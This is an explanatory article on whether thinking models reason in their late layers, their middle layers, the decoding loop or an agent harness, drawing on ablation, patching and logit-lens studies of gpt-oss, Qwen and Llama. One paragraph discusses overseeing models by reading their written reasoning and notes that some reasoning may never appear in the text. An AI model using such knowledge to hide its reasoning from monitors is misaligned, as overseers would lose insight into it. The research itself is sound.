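# Where the reasoning of thinking models happens: late layers, the decoding loop or the surrounding harness

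## How a thinking model produces an answer

A thinking model, or reasoning model, is a language model trained to write out a long stretch of working before its final answer. The extra writing greatly improves accuracy on hard problems in mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about which part of the system carries the reasoning. Some point to the late layers of the network, roughly the last third of the processing blocks that every piece of text passes through. Others point to the middle layers, to the short program that feeds each written word back into the network, or to the larger body of software that gives a model tools and runs it as an agent. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they use "carries" to mean different things, and distinguishing these two sources of disagreement requires a fairly exact understanding of how the system works.

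### One forward pass

OpenAI's gpt-oss, a pair of thinking models released in August 2025, is a convenient example. Newer models are much stronger, but OpenAI published the weights of these two (the numbers learned in training) and documented their inputs and outputs. The larger model has 36 layers and the smaller one has 24, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The gpt-oss vocabulary has 201,088 tokens. The network looks up a vector (a list of 2,880 numbers) for each token and sends it through the layers in order. One run from the first layer to the last is called a forward pass.

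Each layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions in the text. For each token, it computes weights over that token and the ones before it, then adds in a weighted mixture of information from those positions. The MLP applies the same nonlinear transformation to each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes a rough division of labour in which attention routes and combines information while MLPs often transform it or retrieve facts. Actual models are more complicated. In gpt-oss, for example, every other attention layer reaches back only 128 tokens, and the MLP consists of many separate "experts", of which each token uses four.

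Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the whole layer in a form that comes down to three lines:

$$a_l = \mathrm{Attention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))$$

$$m_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l + a_l))$$

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l$$

Here $h_l$ stands for the vectors that enter layer $l$, one per token, and Norm rescales a vector so that its numbers stay in a workable range. The plus signs in the last line matter most. A layer does not replace what it receives; it adds to it. So with $L$ layers, the vector at the top is the original token vector plus everything that any layer has added on the way:

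$$h_{L+1} = h_1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (a_l + m_l)$$

This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, but every layer reads from it and writes to it, and what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Because each layer's output is added to the stream, a researcher can compute the contribution of layer $l$ as $h_{l+1} - h_l$ and subtract it, which makes most experiments on layers possible. The layers are still not independent, because what layer 20 adds depends on what layers 1 to 19 have already written.

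After the last layer, an output matrix turns the last token's final vector into a score for each of the 201,088 tokens in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token, which are the output of the forward pass.

### The decoding loop and the thinking text

A separate program, the decoding loop, generates text from the network's output. It picks one token from the distribution, either at random in proportion to the probabilities or by taking the most probable, appends it to the text and runs the network again. It repeats this with the same weights until it picks a stop token. In practice, the program keeps the intermediate results for earlier tokens so that each new pass only has to process the newest one, which saves computation and changes nothing else.

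The same loop produces the thinking text. The harmony format, which OpenAI (2025) designed for gpt-oss, divides the model's output into channels: analysis for the working, commentary for most tool calls, and final for what the user should read. Special tokens mark where a message starts, which channel it belongs to and where it ends. In OpenAI's example, the model is asked what 2 + 2 is. It opens the analysis channel, writes that this is simple arithmetic, closes that message, opens the final channel and gives the sum. The guide also prints this reply as 36 token numbers: 18 for the working, 8 for the answer, and 10 for markers and labels. Producing them takes 36 forward passes through one network with one output matrix, and the model switches from thinking to answering by predicting a handful of these tokens.

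The programmer Ronacher (2026) writes in *What Is Reasoning* that reasoning traces "really are just text", which a parser sends to a separate stream once the analysis marker appears. The setting for how hard the model should think is also text. In gpt-oss, it is a line in the system message, the block of instructions at the top of the input, that reads "Reasoning: low", "medium" or "high". OpenAI trained the models to respond to those words with shorter or longer reasoning. Ronacher also describes software that runs DeepSeek's models, where the maximum setting inserts a paragraph of instructions to be thorough and stress-test the logic. In both cases, training has linked a phrase to a behaviour, and the sampling procedure does not change.

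The working is usually not kept after the reply is finished. OpenAI tells developers to drop the analysis text before the next question once a reply has ended in the final channel, so a later turn can draw on the earlier answer but not on the working behind it. While tool calls are still in progress, the software has to pass the working back to the model, because the model may be partway through its reasoning.

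### Two routes to later tokens

Thinking text can only help if something computed at an earlier token reaches a later one. The equations above allow two routes.

Attention is the obvious way for a result computed at one token to reach later tokens. At layer $l$, attention reads the vectors that enter that layer, $h_l$, at the current position and all earlier ones. Those vectors contain only what layers 1 to $l-1$ have written. Suppose layer 20 works something out at the fifth token. The result is in $h_{21}$, so only layers 21 to 36 can read it at later tokens. Attention can carry a result any distance along the text, but each move takes it up at least one layer, so it can move at most 36 times. No layer reads what the top layer writes, which is used only to compute the next-token distribution.

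The other route runs through that distribution. The decoding loop samples a token, the token becomes the input at the next position, and its vector enters at layer 1. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) point out in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* that in a standard transformer (the type of network just described), this is the only way for information to move from deep layers to shallow ones. One token from a vocabulary of size $V$ carries at most $\log_2 V$ bits, which is about 17 for a vocabulary of 100,000 and 17.6 for gpt-oss, whose vector at the top of the stack holds 2,880 numbers. The loop discards the rest of the information in that vector, including which other tokens were nearly as likely.

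Suppose a 36-layer model is asked where a novel's author was born, and the author's name emerges at layer 28, but the layers that can retrieve birthplaces are around layer 18. In a single pass, the name emerges too late for those layers to use. If the model writes the name down, the name re-enters at the first layer, and all 36 layers can work on it. Something similar happens in real models. Tirosh and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Biran and others in which copying the late result back into an earlier layer repaired up to 66% of failures on such two-step questions.

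A written token contributes more than its 17 bits, because the network computes a column of vectors for it, one per layer, and uses them through attention when processing later tokens. A thinking text of 20,000 tokens supplies 20,000 such columns. With fixed weights, the sequence of tokens determines every vector, so a program could delete all the stored vectors, recompute them from the text, and continue as before. The tokens are therefore the complete state of the process, although a human reader may not be able to follow the process by reading them.

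*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper on overseeing models by reading their written reasoning, argues that when a hard problem requires a long enough chain of steps, each needing the result of the one before, the chain has to pass through the text at some point, which then serves as working memory. How long is long enough depends on how many such steps fit into one forward pass, since that number determines how much a model can work out without writing anything. The paper also acknowledges that other relevant reasoning may never appear in the text.

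Some models feed back more than the chosen token. Tirosh and colleagues built one that also feeds back the probabilities of the 1,024 most likely candidates for each token. In a test that required tracking a series of reshufflings of five objects, an ordinary two-layer transformer answering in one pass performed at chance from 12 reshufflings on, even after eight times the standard training. A two-layer model that they trained step by step with the feedback path solved every length in its training range, up to 16. These models are small, and the largest of their language models has a billion parameters, so the result shows that lacking the path can limit a model but not how much it limits a frontier system. Gpt-oss and most other thinking models have only the two routes.

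### Two things people call a harness

The claim that "the harness does the reasoning" is ambiguous because people use "harness" for different things. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an agent harness, or scaffold, as the system that lets a model act as an agent by processing inputs, managing tool calls and returning results. It is separate from an evaluation harness, which runs and grades tests. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes a narrow usage, in which the harness calls the model, handles its tool calls and determines when to stop, while the scaffolding is the instructions, tool descriptions and output format. It also describes a broad usage, in which the harness is everything except the model.

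If "harness" is defined broadly enough to include the decoding loop, the claim that reasoning happens in the harness is almost trivially true, because no model writes a second token without a loop. The claim is much more interesting if it refers to the agent harness, meaning the instructions, tools, memory, retries and stopping rules that surround the decoding loop.

The decoding loop appends only tokens drawn from the model's own distribution, whereas an agent harness adds text from outside. In OpenAI's weather example, the model writes in its analysis channel that it needs a weather function, then writes a call to that function with San Francisco as the location. It ends with a special stop token, which halts the decoding loop. The harness runs the function, appends the result (it is sunny) as a new message and restarts the loop with the model's earlier working still in place. The model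 needs the harness here because the network did not contain the current weather, but it can answer 2 + 2 without one.

Anthropic warns that a test of an agent evaluates the harness and the model working together. This applies to most published agent scores, which do not separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

### Looking inside a forward pass

Layer ablation removes a layer and records what the model can no longer do. Since layers only add to the residual stream, removing layer $s$ means setting $h_{s+1} := h_s$, so the stream passes through unchanged. Gentler versions replace a component's output with its average over many inputs. Barez and colleagues compute a necessity score, one minus the ratio of performance after removal to performance before, so a fall from 80% to 20% gives 0.75. They also recommend removing random components of the same size for comparison. A large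 drop may mean that the layer did the computation in question, or only that the layers above it received input unlike anything in their training. Other parts of the network can also make up for a missing layer, which researchers call the hydra effect, so a small drop doesn't show that the layer was unused.

Activation patching replaces a model's internal vectors with vectors from another run, rather than deleting them as ablation does. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as 37 + 45 and 37 + 46, and saves the internal vectors. She then runs the first prompt again, but replaces the vector at one layer and one position with the corresponding vector from the second run. If the answer moves from 82 to 83, that vector carried the difference. Researchers usually measure the fraction of the gap between the two original outputs that the swap closes. A value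 near 0 means no effect and a value near 1 means a full switch, though values occasionally fall outside that range. Researchers can follow a piece of information through the network by repeating the swap at different layers. But a vector that changes the answer may only be passing on a result that an earlier layer produced.

The logit lens reads an intermediate layer as if it were the last one. It multiplies the residual stream at layer $l$ by the model's own output matrix $W_U$, giving $W_U h_l$, to show which tokens score highest. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020, and some studies now use it to estimate a model's effective depth, the layer at which the model has stopped building features and begun refining its output. The logit lens can miss information in middle layers because they may store it in a format that the output matrix does not fit. In one example from *Eliciting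 Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), it found nothing interpretable in GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, but the tuned lens, which first applies a trained correction for each layer, found readable predictions there. Both lenses are correlational, as Barez and colleagues stress, so a readable result does not show that the model goes on to use the information the lens picked up.

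According to the same survey, most methods for tracing a computation through the network explain one particular token, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to analyse. These methods are a poor match for the length of a thinking model's output. The smaller gpt-oss model, for example, writes an average of more than 20,000 tokens of working per problem on AIME, a competition mathematics test.

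### What "carries the reasoning" can mean

One meaning of "where reasoning happens" is the layer and the position in the text at which a result first appears. If a model adds two numbers in the middle of its working, some set of attention and MLP outputs produced the sum. Patching is the natural tool for finding those outputs, and the lenses are useful for forming hypotheses about them.

People also say that a part carries the reasoning when the model cannot do without it. Ablation tests this, but a part can be indispensable without doing any reasoning. A model could not answer anything without its output matrix, for example. Necessity also depends on what one measures. Csordás and colleagues skipped single layers in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten problems from a set of school mathematics questions. The layers in the second half were about as important as the earlier ones for predicting the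 current token. When they skipped those same layers only at earlier positions and measured the effect on later ones, the effect nearly vanished, except for a few layers at the very top. The late layers are therefore necessary for the next token but apparently not for later computation. But the experiment kept the text fixed with and without the layer, so it measured effects on later positions only through attention. It could not detect whether skipping a late layer would have changed a sampled token and, as a result, the rest of the working.

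The remaining meaning concerns what made a system more accurate than it was before, which one can study by comparing two systems that differ in a single respect. OpenAI tested the larger gpt-oss model at all three effort settings, with the same weights and no tools. As effort increased, its accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose from 50.4% to 80.0% to 92.5%. On MMLU, a broad test that relies more on knowledge, it rose only from 85.9% to 90.0%. The 36 layers were identical throughout, so they alone cannot account for the difference. Yet those layers produced every token of the longer working, so the stack is still the right place to look for where the individual steps happened. One can therefore hold both that the loop accounts for the gain and that the middle layers compute the steps.

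Claims about gains have their own weakness, because the answer depends on which settings are compared. On the same test, the smaller model scored 37.1% at low effort without tools. Adding tools raised this to 57.5%, while raising the effort to high without tools brought it to 91.7%. At high effort, tools added only another seven points. Raising the effort lengthens the working, but it also changes a word in the input of every forward pass, which may alter how the network computes each token. OpenAI's figures do not separate these two effects.

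## The case for the late layers

Most of the evidence that models reason in their late layers comes from removing layers. When researchers remove a deep layer, they find that the model still writes fluently and recalls facts but fails at mathematics. Some conclude that the model reasons in its late layers, but that conclusion needs further argument, because a model can depend on a layer that does none of its reasoning.

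The idea that reasoning happens in the late layers grew out of attempts to shrink models. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed blocks of layers from open models and lightly retrained what was left. They chose the blocks whose output differed least from their input, which were mostly deep ones. Llama-2-70B could lose roughly half of its layers before its MMLU score collapsed, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell as soon as they removed any layers. They concluded that the shallow layers probably store knowledge, while the deeper layers matter for higher-level computation such as mathematical reasoning.

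### One layer at a time

Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, removed one layer at a time, because removing a large block doesn't show which of its layers mattered. They set every attention and MLP weight in a layer to zero, ran the model on a whole test, and then moved on to the next layer. They tested four versions each of Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) and Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers): the base model, one tuned to follow instructions, one distilled from the thinking model DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its written solutions), and one trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The tests were 1,000 problems from GSM8K, the 500 competition problems of MATH500, and 1,000 factual questions from TriviaQA.

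In Qwen, removing layer 23 (the 24th of 28, since numbering starts at 0) made accuracy in mathematics collapse, and removing its neighbours did some harm too. Across both families, removing a critical layer reduced accuracy in mathematics by 60 to 80% of its original value. No layer stood out on TriviaQA, where the worst single removal reduced accuracy by 10 to 30%. The critical layers were the same in all four versions of a model and at all five difficulty levels of MATH500. For the Qwen models, this is about as good as ablation evidence for a late layer gets, because the effect is large, is specific to one kind of task, and occurs at the same layer whether or not the model has been trained to think at length.

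Llama does not fit the late-layer theory. Its critical layers were 15 and 18, half to three-fifths of the way up, and the last third of its stack begins only at about layer 21. Nepal and colleagues claim that reasoning depends on a few specific layers that become important during pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, and that later training does not change which layers matter. They do not claim that reasoning happens in late layers, and only their Qwen results support the theory.

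### The vision-language models

*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) states the late-layer view most explicitly. The model studied is again a Qwen model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes images as well as text. The researchers call their approach "Frankenstein-style" because they take models apart and recombine the pieces. They divided the model's 28 layers into early (0 to 9), middle (10 to 18) and late (19 to 27).

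To find which layers handle vision, the researchers made pairs of images that differed in one respect, such as the number of objects, and swapped the image's vectors at a single layer to see whether the answer changed. Simple recognition depended mainly on the early layers, while reading text, counting and locating objects drew on the early and middle ones. Reasoning doesn't correspond to any particular part of the input, so they couldn't test it with such swaps. Instead, they followed Nepal and colleagues and skipped single layers on GSM8K and MATH500. Most of the drop in performance came from skipping late layers.

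They also capped each answer at 128 tokens, which is too short for the working a thinking model writes on a competition problem. The cap limits how far errors can build up over a solution. But if skipping a layer makes the model wordier, it may run out of tokens before it reaches an answer, and the test would count that as a failure to reason.

In the same study, Li and colleagues examined what reinforcement learning changes in three published training recipes, each of which applies it after supervised training on worked examples. In all three, reinforcement learning increased attention from reasoning tokens to image tokens, mostly in the middle and late layers. To test whether the gains came from those layers, they copied regions of the reinforcement-trained model into the supervised one. Copying the middle and late regions together raised the score on text-only mathematics by 3, 1 and 4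 points in the three recipes. They take this as evidence that the useful changes are in the middle and late layers.

The other combinations in the same table make that hard to accept. Copying the late region alone changed the three scores by −5, +4 and +3 points, while copying the early region alone changed them by −5, +19 and +4. Copying the early layers, which are supposed to matter least, worked at least as well as copying the late ones in every recipe.

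The paper also repeated the reinforcement learning for one recipe, freezing one region at a time so that its weights could not change. The supervised model scored 26 on text-only mathematics, and ordinary reinforcement learning raised the score to 34. The score reached 36 with the early layers frozen, 38 with the middle layers frozen, and 34 with the late layers frozen. The whole gain on this measure therefore survived freezing the late layers, although the paper concludes that preventing updates to them eliminates the gains. Another measure tests whether the model answers a mathematics question correctly both from an image and from a written description of it. On that measure, freezing the late layers reduced the gain from 8 points to 6. The skipping experiment thus supports a role for late layers in short mathematical answers, at least in this model, but the training experiments do not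 show that those layers must change for reasoning to improve.

### The same layers under different tests

The measured effect of removing a layer can depend on how the model is scored. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the models on MMLU in more than one way. When they only compared the probabilities the models assigned to the possible answers, almost all the damage came from removing the first few layers. When the models had to write out their answers, removing middle and deep layers also caused substantial drops. The questions were the same, so the difference has to come from the writing. Either the model reasons more when it writes, or writing gives a missing layer more chances to cause errors.

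On GSM8K, with written solutions, removing layer 6, 23 or 35 hurt Qwen3-8B most, and the largest drops in accuracy exceeded 50 percentage points. Layer 35, the last of 36, has 32 attention heads, each of which computes its own weights over earlier tokens. Removing certain single heads there lowered accuracy by about 60 points, while removing most of the others caused little or no drop. A version of Llama-3.1-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was instead most sensitive in its shallow and middle layers, where the drops again reached about 60 points. Removing any one of the most important heads that Song and colleagues found near its top lowered accuracy by less than one point.

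| Model | Layers | Removals that hurt mathematics most | Position | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 23 | late | Nepal and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | 19 to 27, as a region | late | Li and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 6, 23 and 35 | early, upper middle and last | Song and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 15 and 18 | middle | Nepal and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled | 32 | shallow and middle layers | early to middle | Song and colleagues |

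The claim that reasoning happens in the late layers fits the Qwen2.5 models much better than it fits models in general. Even in the Qwen family, *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the attention heads most involved in composing rules are mainly in the middle layers of the Qwen3 base models, and that removing them hurts reasoning faster than removing heads at random.

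### Damage that compounds

Zeroing a layer removes it at every token the model writes, so a long solution suffers the damage many times. Suppose a solution takes $n$ steps, each step comes out right with probability $p$, and a single error is fatal. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = p^n$$

If removing a layer lowers the per-step accuracy $p$ from 0.99 to 0.90, accuracy on a one-step question falls by about 9%. Accuracy on a ten-step problem falls by about 61%, from 90% to 35%. This is close to the contrast Nepal and colleagues found between facts and mathematics, even though removing the layer in this example harms each step of both tasks equally.

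This explanation is plausible given their set-up. The prompt for most of the Qwen versions asked for step-by-step reasoning in mathematics and a direct, concise answer to the factual questions in TriviaQA. Some of the Llama versions got a step-by-step prompt for the factual questions as well, and still no critical layer appeared, which counts against length as the sole cause. But the grading of the factual questions was lenient. An answer counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in it, so a model could make several mistakes and still be marked correct.

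Compounding cannot explain why layer 23 is the critical one in Qwen, though. Raising $p$ to a power leaves the layers in the same order, so under this simple model the layer whose removal does the most harm over a whole solution is also the one whose removal does the most harm per step. Compounding does widen the differences between layers. Two layers whose removal leaves $p$ at 0.97 and 0.90 look fairly similar on one step, but over ten steps the success rates are 74% and 35%, and the second looks like a specialised reasoning layer.

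Over a very long solution, the stretching should make nearly every layer look critical. With 200 steps, a fall in $p$ from 0.999 to 0.99 lowers accuracy from 82% to 13%. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found something like this in models that think at length. One of them, s1.1-7B, is a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, the network in which layer 23 stood out on shorter problems. Removing almost any single layer substantially lowered accuracy on the 2024 AIME, and they concluded that reasoning depends on layers throughout the network. The AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three percentage points and the ranking of individual layers is noisy. Still, this is the closest test of the late-layer view on actual thinking models, and it showed no special role for the late layers.

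These models' failures also suggest that errors accumulate. Wang and colleagues found that the share of s1.1-7B's solutions repeating the same long string at least ten times rose from 30% to 83% when they removed layer 16, and to 97% when they removed layer 26. Thinking models can normally recover from some mistakes by checking their work, which should limit the accumulation, but removing these layers also damaged that ability. The average number of checks per solution fell from 2.2 to 0.9 without layer 16 and to 0.4 without layer 26. Retraining on worked solutions almost eliminated the verbatim loops but did not restore the original accuracy, so the loops did not account for all of the loss.

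In 2024, Gromov and colleagues tested whether deep layers matter for reasoning or only for writing many tokens. They had their pruned Llama-2-70B write a chain of thought before answering MMLU questions. Its score held up under substantial pruning, as it did without a chain, whereas its GSM8K score fell as soon as pruning began. They took this as initial evidence that deep layers matter for reasoning. But according to a footnote, the unpruned model scored about 43% with the chain and about 69% without it. This weakens the argument considerably, because the chain was not helping even before pruning, and errors in a chain compound only if the answer depends on it.

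A better test removes the chain of reasoning. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), from the same group at New York University Abu Dhabi as Nepal, ran one in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*. They gave models 200 small sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and looked only at the first token of the answer. Removing layers near the middle of Llama still caused large drops in accuracy. No earlier step could have introduced an error, so those layers matter for a single piece of arithmetic. When the models wrote out solutions, arithmetic errors came from removing mid-depth layers in Llama and deeper layers in Qwen, which matches the earlier map of critical layers. The most damaging removals in these two models left the quality of the text largely intact, which rules out a general breakdown in writing as the cause.

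This supports a narrower version of the case. In one of the sample solutions that Nepal and colleagues print, the problem is to find how many hours Joy needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes. Without layer 23, Qwen still plans to find the pages per minute, divide, and convert to hours. It correctly gets 0.4 pages per minute, but then divides 120 by 0.4 and gets 2,400 instead of 300, and converts 2,400 minutes to 30 hours instead of 40. Llama without layer 15 also produces a sensible plan but makes errors in division. Shrestha and colleagues found that removing layer 23 from Qwen also sharply increased the number of unmatched parentheses in code, while removing single layers mostly did not affect the summarising of news articles. This suggests that Qwen's layer 23 is important for getting exact symbols right. Mathematics requires that, but it is only part of reasoning,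 since the model can still produce a plan of what to calculate and in what order.

Measuring how much of the remaining effect comes from compounding would require removing a layer for a single step and then restoring it, which none of these studies did.

### Computing an answer and expressing it

Removing a layer can make a model's answer wrong either because the layer computes the answer or because it helps convert a result from earlier layers into the right word. The drop in accuracy doesn't distinguish between these roles. The late layers are the obvious candidates for the second role because they come just before the output matrix, and some researchers think the second half of the network mostly refines predictions that earlier layers formed.

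The last layer is the clearest case, because it can influence the rest of the solution only by changing which token the decoding loop picks. The heads in layer 35, the last layer of Qwen3-8B, therefore cannot be storing intermediate results for other layers to use, although removing them lowers the score by 60 points. They might complete a calculation before the output, copy a number from earlier in the text, or keep the answer in a format that the grader recognises. Song and colleagues call them reasoning heads, but the removals do not show which of these they do.

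In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried a narrower intervention. They removed only the component of the residual stream that points towards the correct answer's token, at one of four depths between 50% and 97% of the way through the layers, and counted how often the model's answer switched between right and wrong. A switch shows that the model was using that component, but not which layer produced it. They also tried several strengths of removal and reported the one that changed the answer's probability most, which tends to make the effect look larger.

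A large effect in the late layers would be especially hard to interpret, because the direction that they removed comes from the model's output matrix. Near the top of the stack, removing it comes close to deleting the answer just before the model writes it. (The deep-thinking ratio, which counts tokens whose predictions settle only in late layers, has a similar weakness, as a prediction can become readable long after the work behind it.)

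Nepal and colleagues offer some evidence that their critical layers do compute something. At each layer, they clustered the vectors of all the tokens in a long prompt and compared the clusters with those at layer 0. For mathematics, the clusters changed most sharply around the critical layers, at about layers 20 to 25 in Qwen and 13 to 18 in Llama, but for factual questions they hardly changed. Nepal and colleagues think the critical layers relate different kinds of token, such as numbers and operators. They rightly call the analysis exploratory, because it uses one prompt per task, made of many questions and answers strung together, and the model writes nothing. They also found that the loss at Llama's layer 18 came almost entirely from the MLP, which cannot move information between positions. That makes mere copying an unlikely explanation for this layer, but the layer is in the middle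 of the stack rather than late.

An informal experiment on the small model Qwen2-1.5B adds very little to the case for the late layers. A blogger added noise at the bottom of the network, then patched vectors from an ordinary run into layer 24 of 28. The correct token's score rose most, by 1.5, with vectors from layer 24 itself. It rose by 1.3 with vectors from layer 20 and fell by 2.2 with those from layer 16. This order may simply reflect the fact that only the layer 24 vectors were patched into the layer they came from. The study also used only six problems, chosen because the model often got them wrong.

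The second is more interesting and concerns the special token that ends the thinking text in Qwen3-1.7B. When the model wrote this token, a single MLP, at layer 27 of 28, supplied about 40% of the token's score. The experimenter then took the sentence in which the model would eventually state its answer and inserted it earlier in the working, at a point where the model could already answer correctly if forced to. The model immediately stopped thinking in 94% of cases, compared with 8% when the same sentence contained a different number. Disabling four of the late MLPs at the ends of sentences left the writing coherent, but the model could no longer stop. This is one person's write-up, though the interventions are well chosen and the experimenter reports a similar mechanism in two larger models.

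If the result holds up, these late layers compare an answer in the text with one the model has already worked out, and the outcome determines whether the decoding loop continues. This comparison is arguably a small piece of reasoning. It is also another reason a late layer might look essential in an ablation study. A model that has solved a problem but cannot stop will reach the test's token limit, which Nepal and colleagues set at 8,000, and may never state an answer that the grader can count. The printed Qwen solution without layer 23 instead ended normally with a wrong number, but both failures lower the accuracy score equally.

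## The case for the middle layers

The late layers are next to the output, so a model can depend on them heavily even if earlier layers have already done the reasoning. The rival view holds that, roughly, early and middle layers gather and combine information from the text, and late layers mostly refine the choice of the token that expresses the result.

This view builds on two lines of work from 2024. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, whose study Csordás and colleagues summarise, divided the forward pass into four stages. The first layers join word fragments into meaningful units (detokenization), the next build up features of the text (feature engineering), later layers turn those features into candidate predictions (prediction ensembling), and the last narrow the candidates down (residual sharpening). Separately, Gromov and colleagues pruned layers and showed that some tasks depend little on the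 deep layers.

Lad and colleagues also found that models cope well with losing a middle layer and badly with losing an early or late one. If the middle layers did the reasoning, one would expect the reverse. Mathematics is the exception. Csordás and colleagues report that all the earlier studies of skipping and rearranging layers found it more fragile than other tasks, so they used it for most of their own experiments.

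### What each layer adds to the stream

Their main subject was Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They first compared the length of the vector that each layer adds with the length of the residual stream that it adds to:

$$r_l = \frac{\lVert a_l + m_l \rVert}{\lVert h_l \rVert}$$

This ratio is fairly steady through the first half of the network, drops sharply near the middle, and rises again in the last few layers. Some decline is inevitable because the stream grows as layers add to it. If every layer added an unrelated vector of the same length, the ratio at layer $l$ would be about $1/\sqrt{l}$, falling from 0.22 at layer 20 to 0.13 at layer 60. But that decline would be smooth, so it doesn't explain the sudden drop. The drop is steepest for attention, which suggests that the second half of the network takes in little new information from other tokens.

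Length doesn't show what a layer does to the stream, so they also measured direction, using cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a_l + m_l,\, h_l) = \frac{(a_l + m_l)\cdot h_l}{\lVert a_l + m_l \rVert\, \lVert h_l \rVert}$$

A value near zero means the layer writes something unrelated to what the stream already holds. A negative value means the layer erases existing content, and a positive value means it strengthens that content. In Llama, the similarity starts near zero, is mostly positive for a short stretch, and is then mostly negative for the rest of the first half. Near the middle, at about the same place as the drop in length, the similarity turns positive and the layers begin to strengthen existing content.

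The measure is crude, as Csordás and colleagues acknowledge. A layer that strengthens one feature while writing a new one gets a positive score that doesn't reflect the new feature. A late layer could therefore add a small but decisive result and still appear only to amplify existing features.

### Skipping a layer and watching the others

The skipping experiments are better evidence because they intervene on the network. Csordás and colleagues ran a prompt and recorded the stream, then ran it again without layer $s$. For every later layer $l$, they computed how much its contribution had changed, with bars marking the second run:

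$$\frac{\lVert (h_{l+1} - h_l) - (\bar h_{l+1} - \bar h_l) \rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1} - h_l \rVert}$$

A value of 0 means the later layer did exactly what it would have done anyway. Each result is the largest value over all positions and prompts, so a layer that matters only rarely would still show up.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model greatly changed what later layers computed. Skipping one in the second half changed it much less, although the final prediction suffered about as much. The late layers therefore seem to do important work largely independently of one another. Layers that make little use of each other's output can't carry out a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last, so forty late layers may perform far fewer than forty serial steps.

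Results from the logit lens are consistent with this. From around the middle layers, the predictions it reads from the residual stream quickly approach the final ones, as they would if the remaining layers were adjusting an existing prediction.

In the test on future tokens, the second half of the layers had almost no influence. Part of the decline follows from the architecture, since higher layers have fewer layers above them that can use their output. But layer 41 still has 39 such layers above it, so the architecture alone doesn't explain why the influence fades so early.

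The more serious limit is that the text is fixed. In the reading problem, Qwen without layer 23 wrote 2,400 instead of 300 and carried the error through the rest of the solution. With fixed text, the 300 would have stayed even without layer 23, and the layer's influence on later steps might have looked negligible.

The test establishes that Llama's late layers leave almost nothing for later tokens to pick up through attention. If a later step draws directly on an intermediate result, that result probably comes from the first half of the stack. The late layers can affect later steps only through the choice of token. This is substantial evidence for the middle layers, but the late layers could still determine the token choices on which the rest of a solution depends.

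### Harder problems

If a model worked through a problem step by step on its way up the stack, harder problems should use more of the stack. Csordás and colleagues looked for this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance $e_l$:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

They computed the score on MATH, whose competition problems are graded by difficulty, and on MQuAKE, whose questions require chaining a known number of facts. With 20 examples at each level, the score didn't rise with difficulty or with the number of facts.

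The MATH result is weaker evidence than it appears. A harder problem may need a longer solution whose individual steps are no harder, so the depth used per token would not need to change. The score also relies on future positions in a fixed text, so it has the same limitation.

A test on single calculations is more direct. In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers replaced one token's vector at one layer with an average vector that carries no information about the problem, then checked whether the answer changed. In chained sums, all the numbers mattered until about the middle of the network and hardly at all after that. If the model had computed the first part in lower layers and added the last number higher up, replacing the last number's vector would have done damage at layers where replacing those of the first numbers no longer did. The researchers found no sign that the model was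 building one step on another, at least in the examples they examined.

Transformers can learn to use more layers for deeper calculations, as small models did when Csordás and colleagues trained them from scratch on mathematics. The effect was stronger in models that learned to predict only the answers and not the questions. They suggest that trying to predict unpredictable text takes up layers that could otherwise do further computation. Fine-tuning Llama on the same kind of data mostly didn't produce the effect, so the way a model uses its layers seems to form early in training and to be hard to change.

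Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the internal vectors of Qwen2.5 14B from those of the 1.5B model, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. They conclude that the larger model mostly stretches the same computation over more layers. This evidence is suggestive at most, because even the best match can leave a lot unexplained.

### Measuring effective depth

Csordás and colleagues judged the turning point mainly from plots. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, turned it into numbers, with three definitions of effective depth:

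- the layer at which cosine similarity, averaged over whole layers, attention and MLPs, goes from negative to positive;
- the layer at which the KL divergence between the logit-lens prediction and the final one falls below half its maximum (KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when they are identical);
- the first layer at which the overlap between the five most likely tokens under the logit lens and the final five exceeds 0.3.

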